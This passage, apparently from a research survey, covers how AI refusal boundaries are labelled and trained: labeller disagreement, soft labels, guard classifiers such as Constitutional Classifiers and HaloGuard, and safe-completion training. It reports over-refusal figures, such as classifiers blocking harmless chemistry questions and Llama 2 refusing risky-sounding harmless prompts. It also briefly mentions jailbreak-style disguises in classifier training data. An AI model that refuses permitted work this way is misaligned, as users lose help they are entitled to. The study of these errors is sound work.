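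The requests on both lists called for a cautiously worded negative verdict on a real person, organisation or other entity, so GPT-5.6 could not tell the lists apart by the form of the requests. It seems to have learned more about Claude's boundary from close examples on both sides than from a description. But when the researchers assigned every new request a different combination of subject and allegation, the usable share fell to 22.8%. Claude may have been willing to answer requests with some of those combinations. GPT-5.6 may also have learned from the two lists about a few kinds of allegation rather than the boundary as a whole. If so, a prompt with boundary pairs would need pairs from each kind of request it is meant to cover.

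## Labelling studies in which people disagree about borderline cases

A comparison of clear and borderline examples is fair only if both kinds have equally reliable labels. Labels are usually less reliable near the refusal boundary.

### Why labels go wrong near the boundary

Suppose five people label each request independently, each drawing the line between refusing and answering in a slightly different place. The positions of their lines follow a bell curve centred on the policy's boundary. The table gives distances in standard deviations of that curve.

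| Distance from the boundary | Two labellers disagree | Majority of five is wrong | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48% | 32% | 9% |
| 1 | 27% | 3% | 42% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.01% | 89% |

A majority vote corrects nearly all the errors on clear requests but still leaves about a third of the requests closest to the boundary with the wrong label. Keeping only the requests that all five people labelled the same way removes 91% of the closest requests and 11% of the clearest, which leaves the developer with a mostly prototypical training set. One in eight of the closest requests that remain will still have the wrong label, because all five people made the same mistake.

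Real labels show a similar pattern. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, labellers disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful ones and 35.5% of normal ones. Part of the difference arises because "offensive" is the middle category on the scale.

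### Agreement beyond chance

If 95% of requests are harmless, two people who call everything harmless agree perfectly without having judged anything. Researchers therefore use *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether exchanges with a model were harmful. The published totals and agreement rate imply these counts:

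| | Second person: harmful | Second person: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First person: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

They agreed on 972 exchanges, or 92.6%. If each had assigned the same numbers of "harmful" and "safe" labels at random, they would have agreed on "harmful" for 1.5% of exchanges and on "safe" for 76.4%, a total of 77.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.926 − 0.779) ÷ (1 − 0.779), or 0.66. The same raw agreement on a set with equal numbers of harmful and safe exchanges would give a kappa of 0.85, so kappas from differently balanced datasets aren't directly comparable. The table shows that they agreed on only 93 of the 171 exchanges that at least one of them considered harmful.

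*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two labellers.

### How often people disagree

Most safety datasets have three to five labels per item, too few to show how opinion divides. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. Just over 60% of the judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

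In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34%. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A classifier trained on the experts' labels would therefore have a much stricter boundary than one trained on the crowd's. The scoring can't explain why the crowd flagged fewer conversations, because a single "yes" to any detailed safety question made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

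Agreement also varied with raters' backgrounds, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a chance-corrected measure, while white raters agreed most on two other measures.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studies five years of decisions that moderators made on the job in 24 Reddit communities, many of them political. The log contains 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. The paper counts a case as disputed if different moderators took opposite actions on it, and 13.5% of all actions were on disputed cases.

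Many of those disputes began with a crude keyword filter. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". This was a mistake about alarming wording that no informed judge would defend. The paper reports that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, but also that 54% of disputed actions belonged to cases without any bot. These figures are hard to reconcile. Depending on which is closer to the truth, disputes between humans make up roughly 1% to 7% of the log.

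Even 7% probably understates how often moderators would disagree, because most comments never got a second opinion (the log has only about 1.15 actions per comment). *Venire* (2024) describes two earlier studies in which Reddit moderators reviewed the same comments. The moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one study, with a kappa of 0.46, and on 13% in the other.

The type of rule predicted disputes. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech and harassment were also overrepresented, while moderators seldom disagreed about formatting or spam. Judging trolling requires guessing someone's intentions, whereas checking a formatting rule may only require counting the characters in a title. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues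 interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones, though senior moderators may also feel freer to overrule others.

Language models also did worst on the cases that humans disagreed about. Llama 70B, given each community's rules, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 where a human had corrected a bot, and 0.51 where humans had disagreed, which is close to the 0.5 or so expected from guessing.

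People agree fairly well about whether a response is a refusal. Fleiss' kappa was 0.80 in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), and pairs of annotators in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) had kappas of 0.63 to 0.79 on 50 responses. Whether a request is harmful enough to refuse is less certain. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard classifiers, and matched the original label on 72.5%. They changed 15.2% of the labels from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%) than among the rest (7.0%).

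Language models used as labellers also give conflicting labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, compared the labels that five models gave to responses about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models gave different labels to 10% to 20% of the responses.

### Careless errors, ambiguous rules and different values

Oesterling and colleagues also looked at why raters disagreed in DICES. They learned a few simple rules, such as "unsafe if the user says this and the model does that", from each rater's labels and compared them with rules learned from the experts' labels. They distinguish three sources of disagreement, each needing its own remedy.

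| Source | Example from DICES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Some raters judged the user's provocation instead of the chatbot's reply | Clarify the task and relabel |
| Ambiguous rule | Some raters thought that changing the subject was not a safe enough reply to a harmful remark | Rewrite the rule |
| Different values | Millennials were more likely than older raters to call a reply unsafe when it was kind to a flat-earther and then changed the subject | Decide whose judgment counts, or keep the spread of judgments |

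The method's rules can only mark a reply as unsafe, so they can explain why some raters flag more than the experts but not why the crowd's majority usually flagged less. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that whatever any group considers harmful counts as unsafe. This could only increase flagging, so a developer who trained on the result should expect more over-refusal.

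It is difficult to separate the three sources of disagreement with only a few labels per item. HateXplain provides some evidence because its labellers highlighted the words that justified their choices. Muhumuza and colleagues examined posts that some labellers called "hateful" and others called "offensive". In 58.2% of the pairs with different labels, the two people's highlighted words overlapped by at least half. Labellers who highlight the same words have probably read the post carefully, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these disagreements. The overlap can't show whether the definition of "hateful" was vague or the labellers held different values.

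In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested remedies for ambiguous rules that they borrowed from law. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into rules and asked five models whether responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. Telling the models how to read a rule (for instance, narrowly or broadly) generally reduced disagreement, but which instruction helped depended on the rule.

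Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. One rewrite changed "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty to "not promote or condone" them, and average disagreement among twelve simulated readers fell from 0.265 to 0.027, where 0 means they all agree. But the new rule also requires less. A literal reader could say that an answer about polling hours breaks the old rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, while almost any ordinary answer satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intentions.

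Clarifying a rule can also require a choice between values. A ban on fake political content leaves it unclear whether an AI system should write a spoof concession speech. Adding "except satire that no reasonable reader would believe" would settle many such requests, but whoever adds it has to decide that satire deserves an exception.

### Training on contested cases

The simplest way to handle a contested case is to leave it out, and the most common is to give it the majority's label. A third option is a *soft label*, which records how the labellers divided. If three of five people would refuse a request, its soft label is 60% refuse and 40% answer, and the training loss is

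loss = −0.6 × log P(refuse) − 0.4 × log P(answer)

This loss is lowest when the model gives refusal a probability of 60%. With the majority label, the loss would keep falling as that probability approached 100%.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people systematically disagree, the spread of their labels is a much better training target than any single vote. Training on soft labels, which record this spread, brings a model's predictions closer to it. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), the KL divergence between predicted and actual spreads, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.36 with soft labels and 0.57 with majority labels. Soft labels don't necessarily make the model's decisions more accurate, as Muhumuza and colleagues found when they trained three versions of a small language model on HateXplain.

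| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong between "hateful" and "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate output for each labeller, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

The drop in accuracy on disputed posts is less serious than it looks, because accuracy here means matching the majority. When three people split two to one, a labeller picked at random from the three matches the majority only 67% of the time. The last column shows the useful difference, which is that the models that learned from the disagreement were less confident when they were wrong.

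Developers may be able to get most of this benefit without retraining. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, used 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram that five people had graded for severity. The five agreed on the grade for only 4.1% of them, despite having a rubric with examples. Adjusting the probabilities of a model trained on majority labels, after training, captured most of the improvement in matching the spread of grades, and training on soft labels added little. The main comparison leaves out another 1,757 comments that had no single most common grade, so it is least informative about the most contested ones. On a second dataset, predicting the spread matched both men's and women's judgments better but didn't narrow the gap between them, because one model gives one prediction per comment.

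The standard adjustment, *temperature scaling*, divides a model's scores by a fixed number. With two labels, it might turn a 95% probability of harm into 81%, but it never moves a request across the 50% line, so a guard classifier that blocks everything above 50% would make the same decisions as before. The adjustment matters if the developer uses the probability itself, for example by sending every request between 30% and 70% to a person. Even models trained on soft labels may be poor at identifying which cases people dispute. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic posts, such models were barely better than a simple word-frequency method at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones.

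All these tests used classifiers, which can report a probability, whereas an assistant has to either help or decline. If safety fine-tuning turned the labellers' disagreement about the spoof speech into a 60% chance of refusing, the assistant would sometimes refuse to write the speech and sometimes write it in response to identical requests.

### A "controversial" label

A fourth option is to give contested cases their own category. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard classifier that sorts requests and responses into safe, controversial and unsafe. Deployers can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table shows F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version on three sets of prompts created under different policies.

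| Test set | Trained with two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The right mode raises the score by 5 to 10 points, and the wrong one lowers it by 2 to 11. For its headline averages, the team chose the better mode for each test set after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose in advance, but could do so by labelling a small sample under their own policy.

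The "controversial" label records disagreement between two models, not between people. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe training examples made a model more permissive about borderline cases, so they varied the mixture to train one strict model and one loose one. (The paper is inconsistent about which mixture produced the strict model.) Both models then labelled data that neither had seen, and the team marked an item as controversial when the two labels conflicted. This procedure finds items close to the models' own boundary. It could miss the spoof speech if both models gave the same answer, and it could include the false election reminder, which is hard for a model but has a settled answer.

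### Settling cases by precedent

People who can't agree on a principle can sometimes agree on a particular case, which is the main argument for precedent in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose collecting such agreements. They gathered 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, then asked 20 legal experts which facts would change the appropriate response. For a question from a mobile game company, these facts included whether children play the game and whether advertisers collect data. GPT-4 then wrote variations of the questions, changing one fact at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate five types of response to each case, from a refusal to specific advice.

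Such variations resemble near misses, and a pair that receives opposite rulings is a boundary pair. One version of the spoof speech could carry a clear satire label, another could be texted to voters, and a third could appear a month after the election. People who disagree about the original might agree about all three. Feng and colleagues warn that ambiguous cases may make weak precedents, and they let participants add missing details before anyone rates the case again. Their paper describes the process but doesn't test whether it improves a model's behavior.

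*Case as Judge* (2026) applies precedent to content moderation. Its system classifies a new post by a vote among the labels of similar past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and a case with subtle signs of harm counts only if the new post matches it very closely, which helps avoid flagging safe posts. A developer can change the policy by relabelling or adding cases, without retraining the model.

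### Leaving contested cases out

If a developer drops every contested case from the training data, the model will still have to respond to such requests, and its pretraining, the wording of nearby examples and the random seed will determine which ones it refuses. Filtering by disagreement also removes borderline examples that have a settled answer but that some labellers misread, so even more of the model's behaviour depends on those factors.

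Muhumuza and colleagues object to majority labels because they present a contested judgment as fact, and a model trained on them becomes confident where people disagree. Their evidence comes from one hate-speech dataset, and they hypothesize that the same applies to safety classifiers. The halving procedure also showed that wrong labels do the most harm near the boundary.

The objection is strong when the label comes from a three-to-two vote among whichever five people happened to see the request. It is weaker when someone responsible for the policy has made a decision. A company that tells its assistant to write political spoofs only if they carry a satire label is stating what its product will do, without claiming that everyone agrees. The assistant can be confident about that rule and still tell a user that people disagree over it. If nobody has made the decision, leaving the case out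 of the training data at least avoids training the model on a three-to-two vote, and the developer can test how the model responds before users encounter the behavior.

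## What builders of safety classifiers and assistants report

Several companies now write their decisions about difficult cases into a policy and generate training examples from it. Their reports are weaker evidence about the choice of examples than a controlled experiment, because the model, the amount of data and the blocking threshold change along with the examples. But some reports include refusal rates on real traffic, which none of the fine-tuning experiments measured.

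### From a written policy to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe guard classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Training starts from a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content, which they call a constitution. (Anthropic uses the same name for a separate document about Claude's values.)

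A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless responses to them. A filter removes accidental refusals. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases the examples and inserts them into known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It also adds ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tunes two classifiers, one to check the request and one to check the response as Claude writes it. To change the policy, a developer edits the list and generates new data.

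One version covers only chemical weapons. Its permitted list has three groups:

| Permitted group | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Making soap, the colours of fireworks, very basic information about chemical weapons |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Phishing, counterfeiting money, planning an assassination |
| Harmless and not chemistry | Making a sandwich, purifying natural gas, developing "release systems" for a computer program |

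The list of permitted requests includes all three kinds of harmless example. The sandwich request is prototypical. The entries that mention "purifying" and "release systems" look risky because they echo the restricted list, which covers purifying chemical agents and building release systems for weapons. Requests for basic information about chemical weapons are much closer to the boundary. Planning an assassination is also permitted, because these classifiers screen only for chemical weapons.

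### How harmless examples improve detection

Including the data generated from the permitted list improved detection of harmful content by over 40%, even though the comparison classifiers already had the pool of ordinary harmless conversations. Harmless examples can improve detection because Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier that gives soap-making questions high harm scores needs a high threshold to let them through, and that threshold also lets through more requests about weapons.

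Leaving out any one of the three groups reduced performance, especially for the classifier that checks responses. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. Leaving out a group also made the training set smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

In preliminary tests, the team also found topics that an earlier version wrongly blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained, which reduced false alarms. This is a practical form of active learning that selects examples the classifier got wrong instead of examples it was unsure about.

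In Sharma and colleagues' work, automated red teaming, in which a model invents attacks, also produced harmless queries about dangerous topics. They left this data out for their chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless queries were too similar to the restricted categories and made the training data noisier. Red-teaming data had improved an earlier prototype, however, and they give no figures for the harm it did later. They also say that controlled experiments don't support all of their practical advice. The likely problem is wrong labels, since a query about a nerve agent can move from general chemistry into restricted detail. This is a reason to check close examples carefully, but it doesn't show that correctly labelled ones do harm.

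Classifiers also did better when built on a model with only pretraining than on one that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model trained to be harmless may have learned to treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with a policy that covers only chemical weapons. If so, new examples have to correct that earlier training as well as teach the new policy.

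They also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with training examples it had misclassified when given no examples, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Adding more of these examples generally improved detection, but even with 32 in the prompt, the model did worse than a smaller fine-tuned classifier. They didn't test the same number of random examples, so the improvement may not come from choosing examples the model had misclassified.

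### Refusal rates on real traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the same method for generating data but redesigned the classifiers. The new system reads each response together with the request. A low-compute check on Claude's internal state sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. The table shows the effect of each version on Anthropic's traffic.

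| Version | Restricted content | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Four kinds of weapon | About 44% |
| Improved version, 2025 | Four kinds of weapon | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Older design, retested for the 2026 paper | Four kinds of weapon | 0.073% |
| Redesigned system, 2026 | Four kinds of weapon | 0.050% |

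Better examples can't account for all of the drop after the prototype. Anthropic greatly expanded the permitted list, but it also adjusted the thresholds, trained on more data and added more ways of disguising requests.

The 2026 paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% it found when it retested the older design. It also compares the new rate with the 0.38% reported earlier, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. Thresholds also explain much of the low rate. For the older design, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. When a developer fixes the refusal rate this way, better training data mainly helps the classifier catch more attacks. They suggest future work on synthetic data that targets the intended boundary.

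A classifier can also have a low overall refusal rate but often over-refuse on a rare topic. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. If one request in a thousand were as advanced as GPQA's questions, blocking 26% of them would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. On real users' chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond those that Claude refused, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

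### A harmless counterpart for every kind of harm

*HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes HaloGuard, two open guard classifiers with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters that check requests in many languages. Boundary pairs are central to the design of their training data, which comes from 46 policy files, 29 on harmful topics and 17 on ordinary ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories.

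Every harmful subcategory has one harmless counterpart on the same topic. The counterpart keeps as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose to one of nine legitimate kinds, including legal, historical and forensic. For the use of accelerants in arson, the policy file lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern". It also lists the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, such as analysing a fire investigation report.

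The one-to-one rule applies to subcategories, not to individual prompts. The source data contains 231,231 prompts with a specific partner, which is a minority of the total. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35% | Teach the classifier what to block |
| Harmless, near a boundary | 48% | Prevent false alarms on sensitive topics |
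| Ordinary harmless | 17% | Prevent false alarms on everyday requests |

*HALOGUARD 1.0* treats false alarms near a boundary and false alarms on everyday requests as separate problems that need separate data. This agrees with the fine-tuning results for political boundary pairs. Some of the everyday requests are also difficult, because they imitate the role-play and claims of authority that people use in jailbreaks.

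A classifier can learn to associate a feature with harm if that feature appears only in the harmful examples. Early in the project, the developers made the mistake of translating only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both members of each pair. For the same reason, they apply disguises such as role-play to both harmful and harmless prompts.

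### HaloGuard's error rates

The next table gives HaloGuard's results on seven benchmarks and in a separate breakdown by language.

| Test | 0.8B: harmless flagged | 0.8B: harmful missed | 4B: harmless flagged | 4B: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks | 4.3% | 9.5% | 3.5% or 4.7% | 9.6% or 7.7% |
| Same, after correcting labels | 3.2% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| By language: English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
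| By language: South Asian | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| By language: Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The report gives two inconsistent sets of figures for the larger model on the seven benchmarks. It is also inconsistent about the smaller model's false-alarm rate in English. The text beside the language results gives 4.3%, which is the model's figure from the seven benchmarks, but the table there gives 22.1%. Whatever the reason for the difference, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the test.

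The corrected rates are probably too low. Astroware reviewed 1,420 prompts on which HaloGuard disagreed with a benchmark's label and judged the label wrong for 51.5% of them. Some of these corrections are convincing, such as treating a request for a joke about men as harmless. But the review covered only disagreements, so any prompt that HaloGuard and the benchmark both got wrong still counts as correct. Astroware also judged the labels by HaloGuard's own policy.

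On the original labels, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best older guard. Its largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, whose training portions the developers had used as style guides for their own prompts. On PolyGuardPrompts, an outside test in 17 languages, its F1 was 86.1, a point below the best older guard's. Unlike XSTest, none of the seven main benchmarks specialises in over-refusal.

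The HaloGuard report shows that a company can build boundary pairs across a wide policy and get a competitive classifier, but it doesn't show how much the pairs contributed to HaloGuard's lead over older guards. It contains no experiment that removes the harmless counterparts or replaces them with the same number of other harmless prompts, and the older guards also differ from HaloGuard in their underlying models, policies and amounts of data. The developer carried out all the testing.

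### Clear and difficult examples together

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately mixes clear and difficult cases. A language model scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on two scales. *Clarity* measures whether the text contains enough information to classify it reliably. *Difficulty* measures how much reasoning a guard classifier would need, based partly on how close the text is to the boundary between safety categories. Under the instructions, the model should not give a high difficulty score just because an example is noisy or incomplete.

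Scoring clarity and difficulty separately is useful because a difficult example with high clarity is close to what a developer wants from a borderline example. Low clarity means informed judges might disagree on the label. The false election reminder would score high on both, while the spoof concession speech would probably score lower on clarity.

Pham and colleagues then sampled 1,000 cases across the range of scores, but didn't compare this mixture with sets of only clear or only difficult cases. The classifier made its large gains on AI agents' action logs and on policies it had not seen before. They presented each case in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's log, and trained the classifier to represent these versions similarly. Without that training objective, average F1 on the new kinds of input fell by about 20 points.

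In one comparison, Pham and colleagues replaced the training objective with one that pulls every unsafe case towards a single average and every safe case towards another. Average F1 fell from 69 to 50. When each case had its own average across formats, F1 was 66. They conclude that one average is too coarse because unsafe cases involve very different harms and situations. The experiment kept the same examples, so it is evidence against summarising all harm in one prototype but doesn't count against including clear examples.

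Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, tested the effect of a small set of difficult examples on a general classifier that doesn't deal with refusals. The classifier decides whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. After training on about 419,000 examples, it went through one more round that used 323 difficult ones, including cases where the answer depended on a negation or a changed number. Its F1 stayed at 0.825, but its rate of high-confidence errors fell from 5.6% to 4.9%.

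A guard classifier that sends uncertain cases to a person could benefit from that change even if its overall accuracy stayed the same. But Chandrasekaran didn't run an extra round with 323 random examples, so the improvement may come from further training alone.

### Examples in assistant developers' documents

Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) gives an early measurement of false refusals. As the share of safety data in training increased, refusals of 210 harmless prompts that looked risky rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary requests, refusals never exceeded 0.05%. Meta called the 210 prompts borderline, but many looked risky because of their wording, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta added a borderline dataset to the training data and used a higher proportion of it in the more difficult risk areas. Meta credited the balance between adversarial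 and borderline examples with keeping false refusals low, but didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the borderline set.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behavior, illustrates many rules with sample requests and compares better and worse responses. The first version (2024) included a pair of shoplifting requests on either side of the refusal boundary. The assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. In its commentary, OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shop owner and get much the same information. The example therefore teaches the model both which request to answer and how much benefit of the doubt to give.

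Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on reasons. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response for the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are worth answering even if most senders mean harm. The constitution also warns that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. For instance, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might generalize to putting its own protection ahead of people's needs.

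This is the same concern as the spread of refusals in fine-tuning, but about a model's idea of its own motives. Neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's constitution includes measurements of how its examples or reasons affect the two refusal errors, so they are evidence of what developers intend but not of what works.

### Rewarding a safe partial answer

OpenAI has also changed what it trains a model to do near the boundary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that judges the safety of the response instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples that reason about the written policy. It then tries out responses, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Responses earn more reward if they help directly or offer a safe alternative, and any unsafe content reduces the reward in proportion to its severity.

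Suppose someone asks how people forge absentee ballots. The scores below are invented, and the reward is simply safety multiplied by helpfulness.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| How officials detect forged ballots, with past cases | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Step-by-step instructions for forging one | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under ordinary refusal training, the developer has to label a question about forgery "refuse" or "answer", so the model may learn either to withhold useful information or to give instructions for forgery. With a graded reward, the model can learn to explain how forgery is detected and leave out the instructions.

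OpenAI reports that the method made responses to dual-use requests safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the model substantially more helpful. Human and automated judges consistently preferred its responses to those of refusal-trained models. The evidence includes controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5, which was trained with the method, with the earlier model o3. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training.

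A borderline example can then show the model which of two similar responses to the same request goes too far, rather than which of two similar requests to refuse. The most informative pair might be two answers about ballot forgery that differ only in one detail a forger could use. For the friendly reminder with the wrong date, a good response could be a reminder with the correct date. The model still has to detect that the requested date is wrong, so boundary pairs of requests remain useful for teaching it to do that.

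Partial answers may also make some contested cases easier. An assistant could write the spoof concession speech with a prominent satire label, which might satisfy people who disagree about the original request. But someone still has to tell the grader how serious an unlabelled spoof would be, so people would disagree about how to score the response instead of how to classify the request.

Some later work keeps the binary choice between refusing and complying. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the decision to refuse and changes only the wording of the reply, so that it explains the refusal and offers something constructive. A guard classifier that can only block or allow a request cannot give a partial answer, so its developer still has to decide whether each example should be blocked or allowed.
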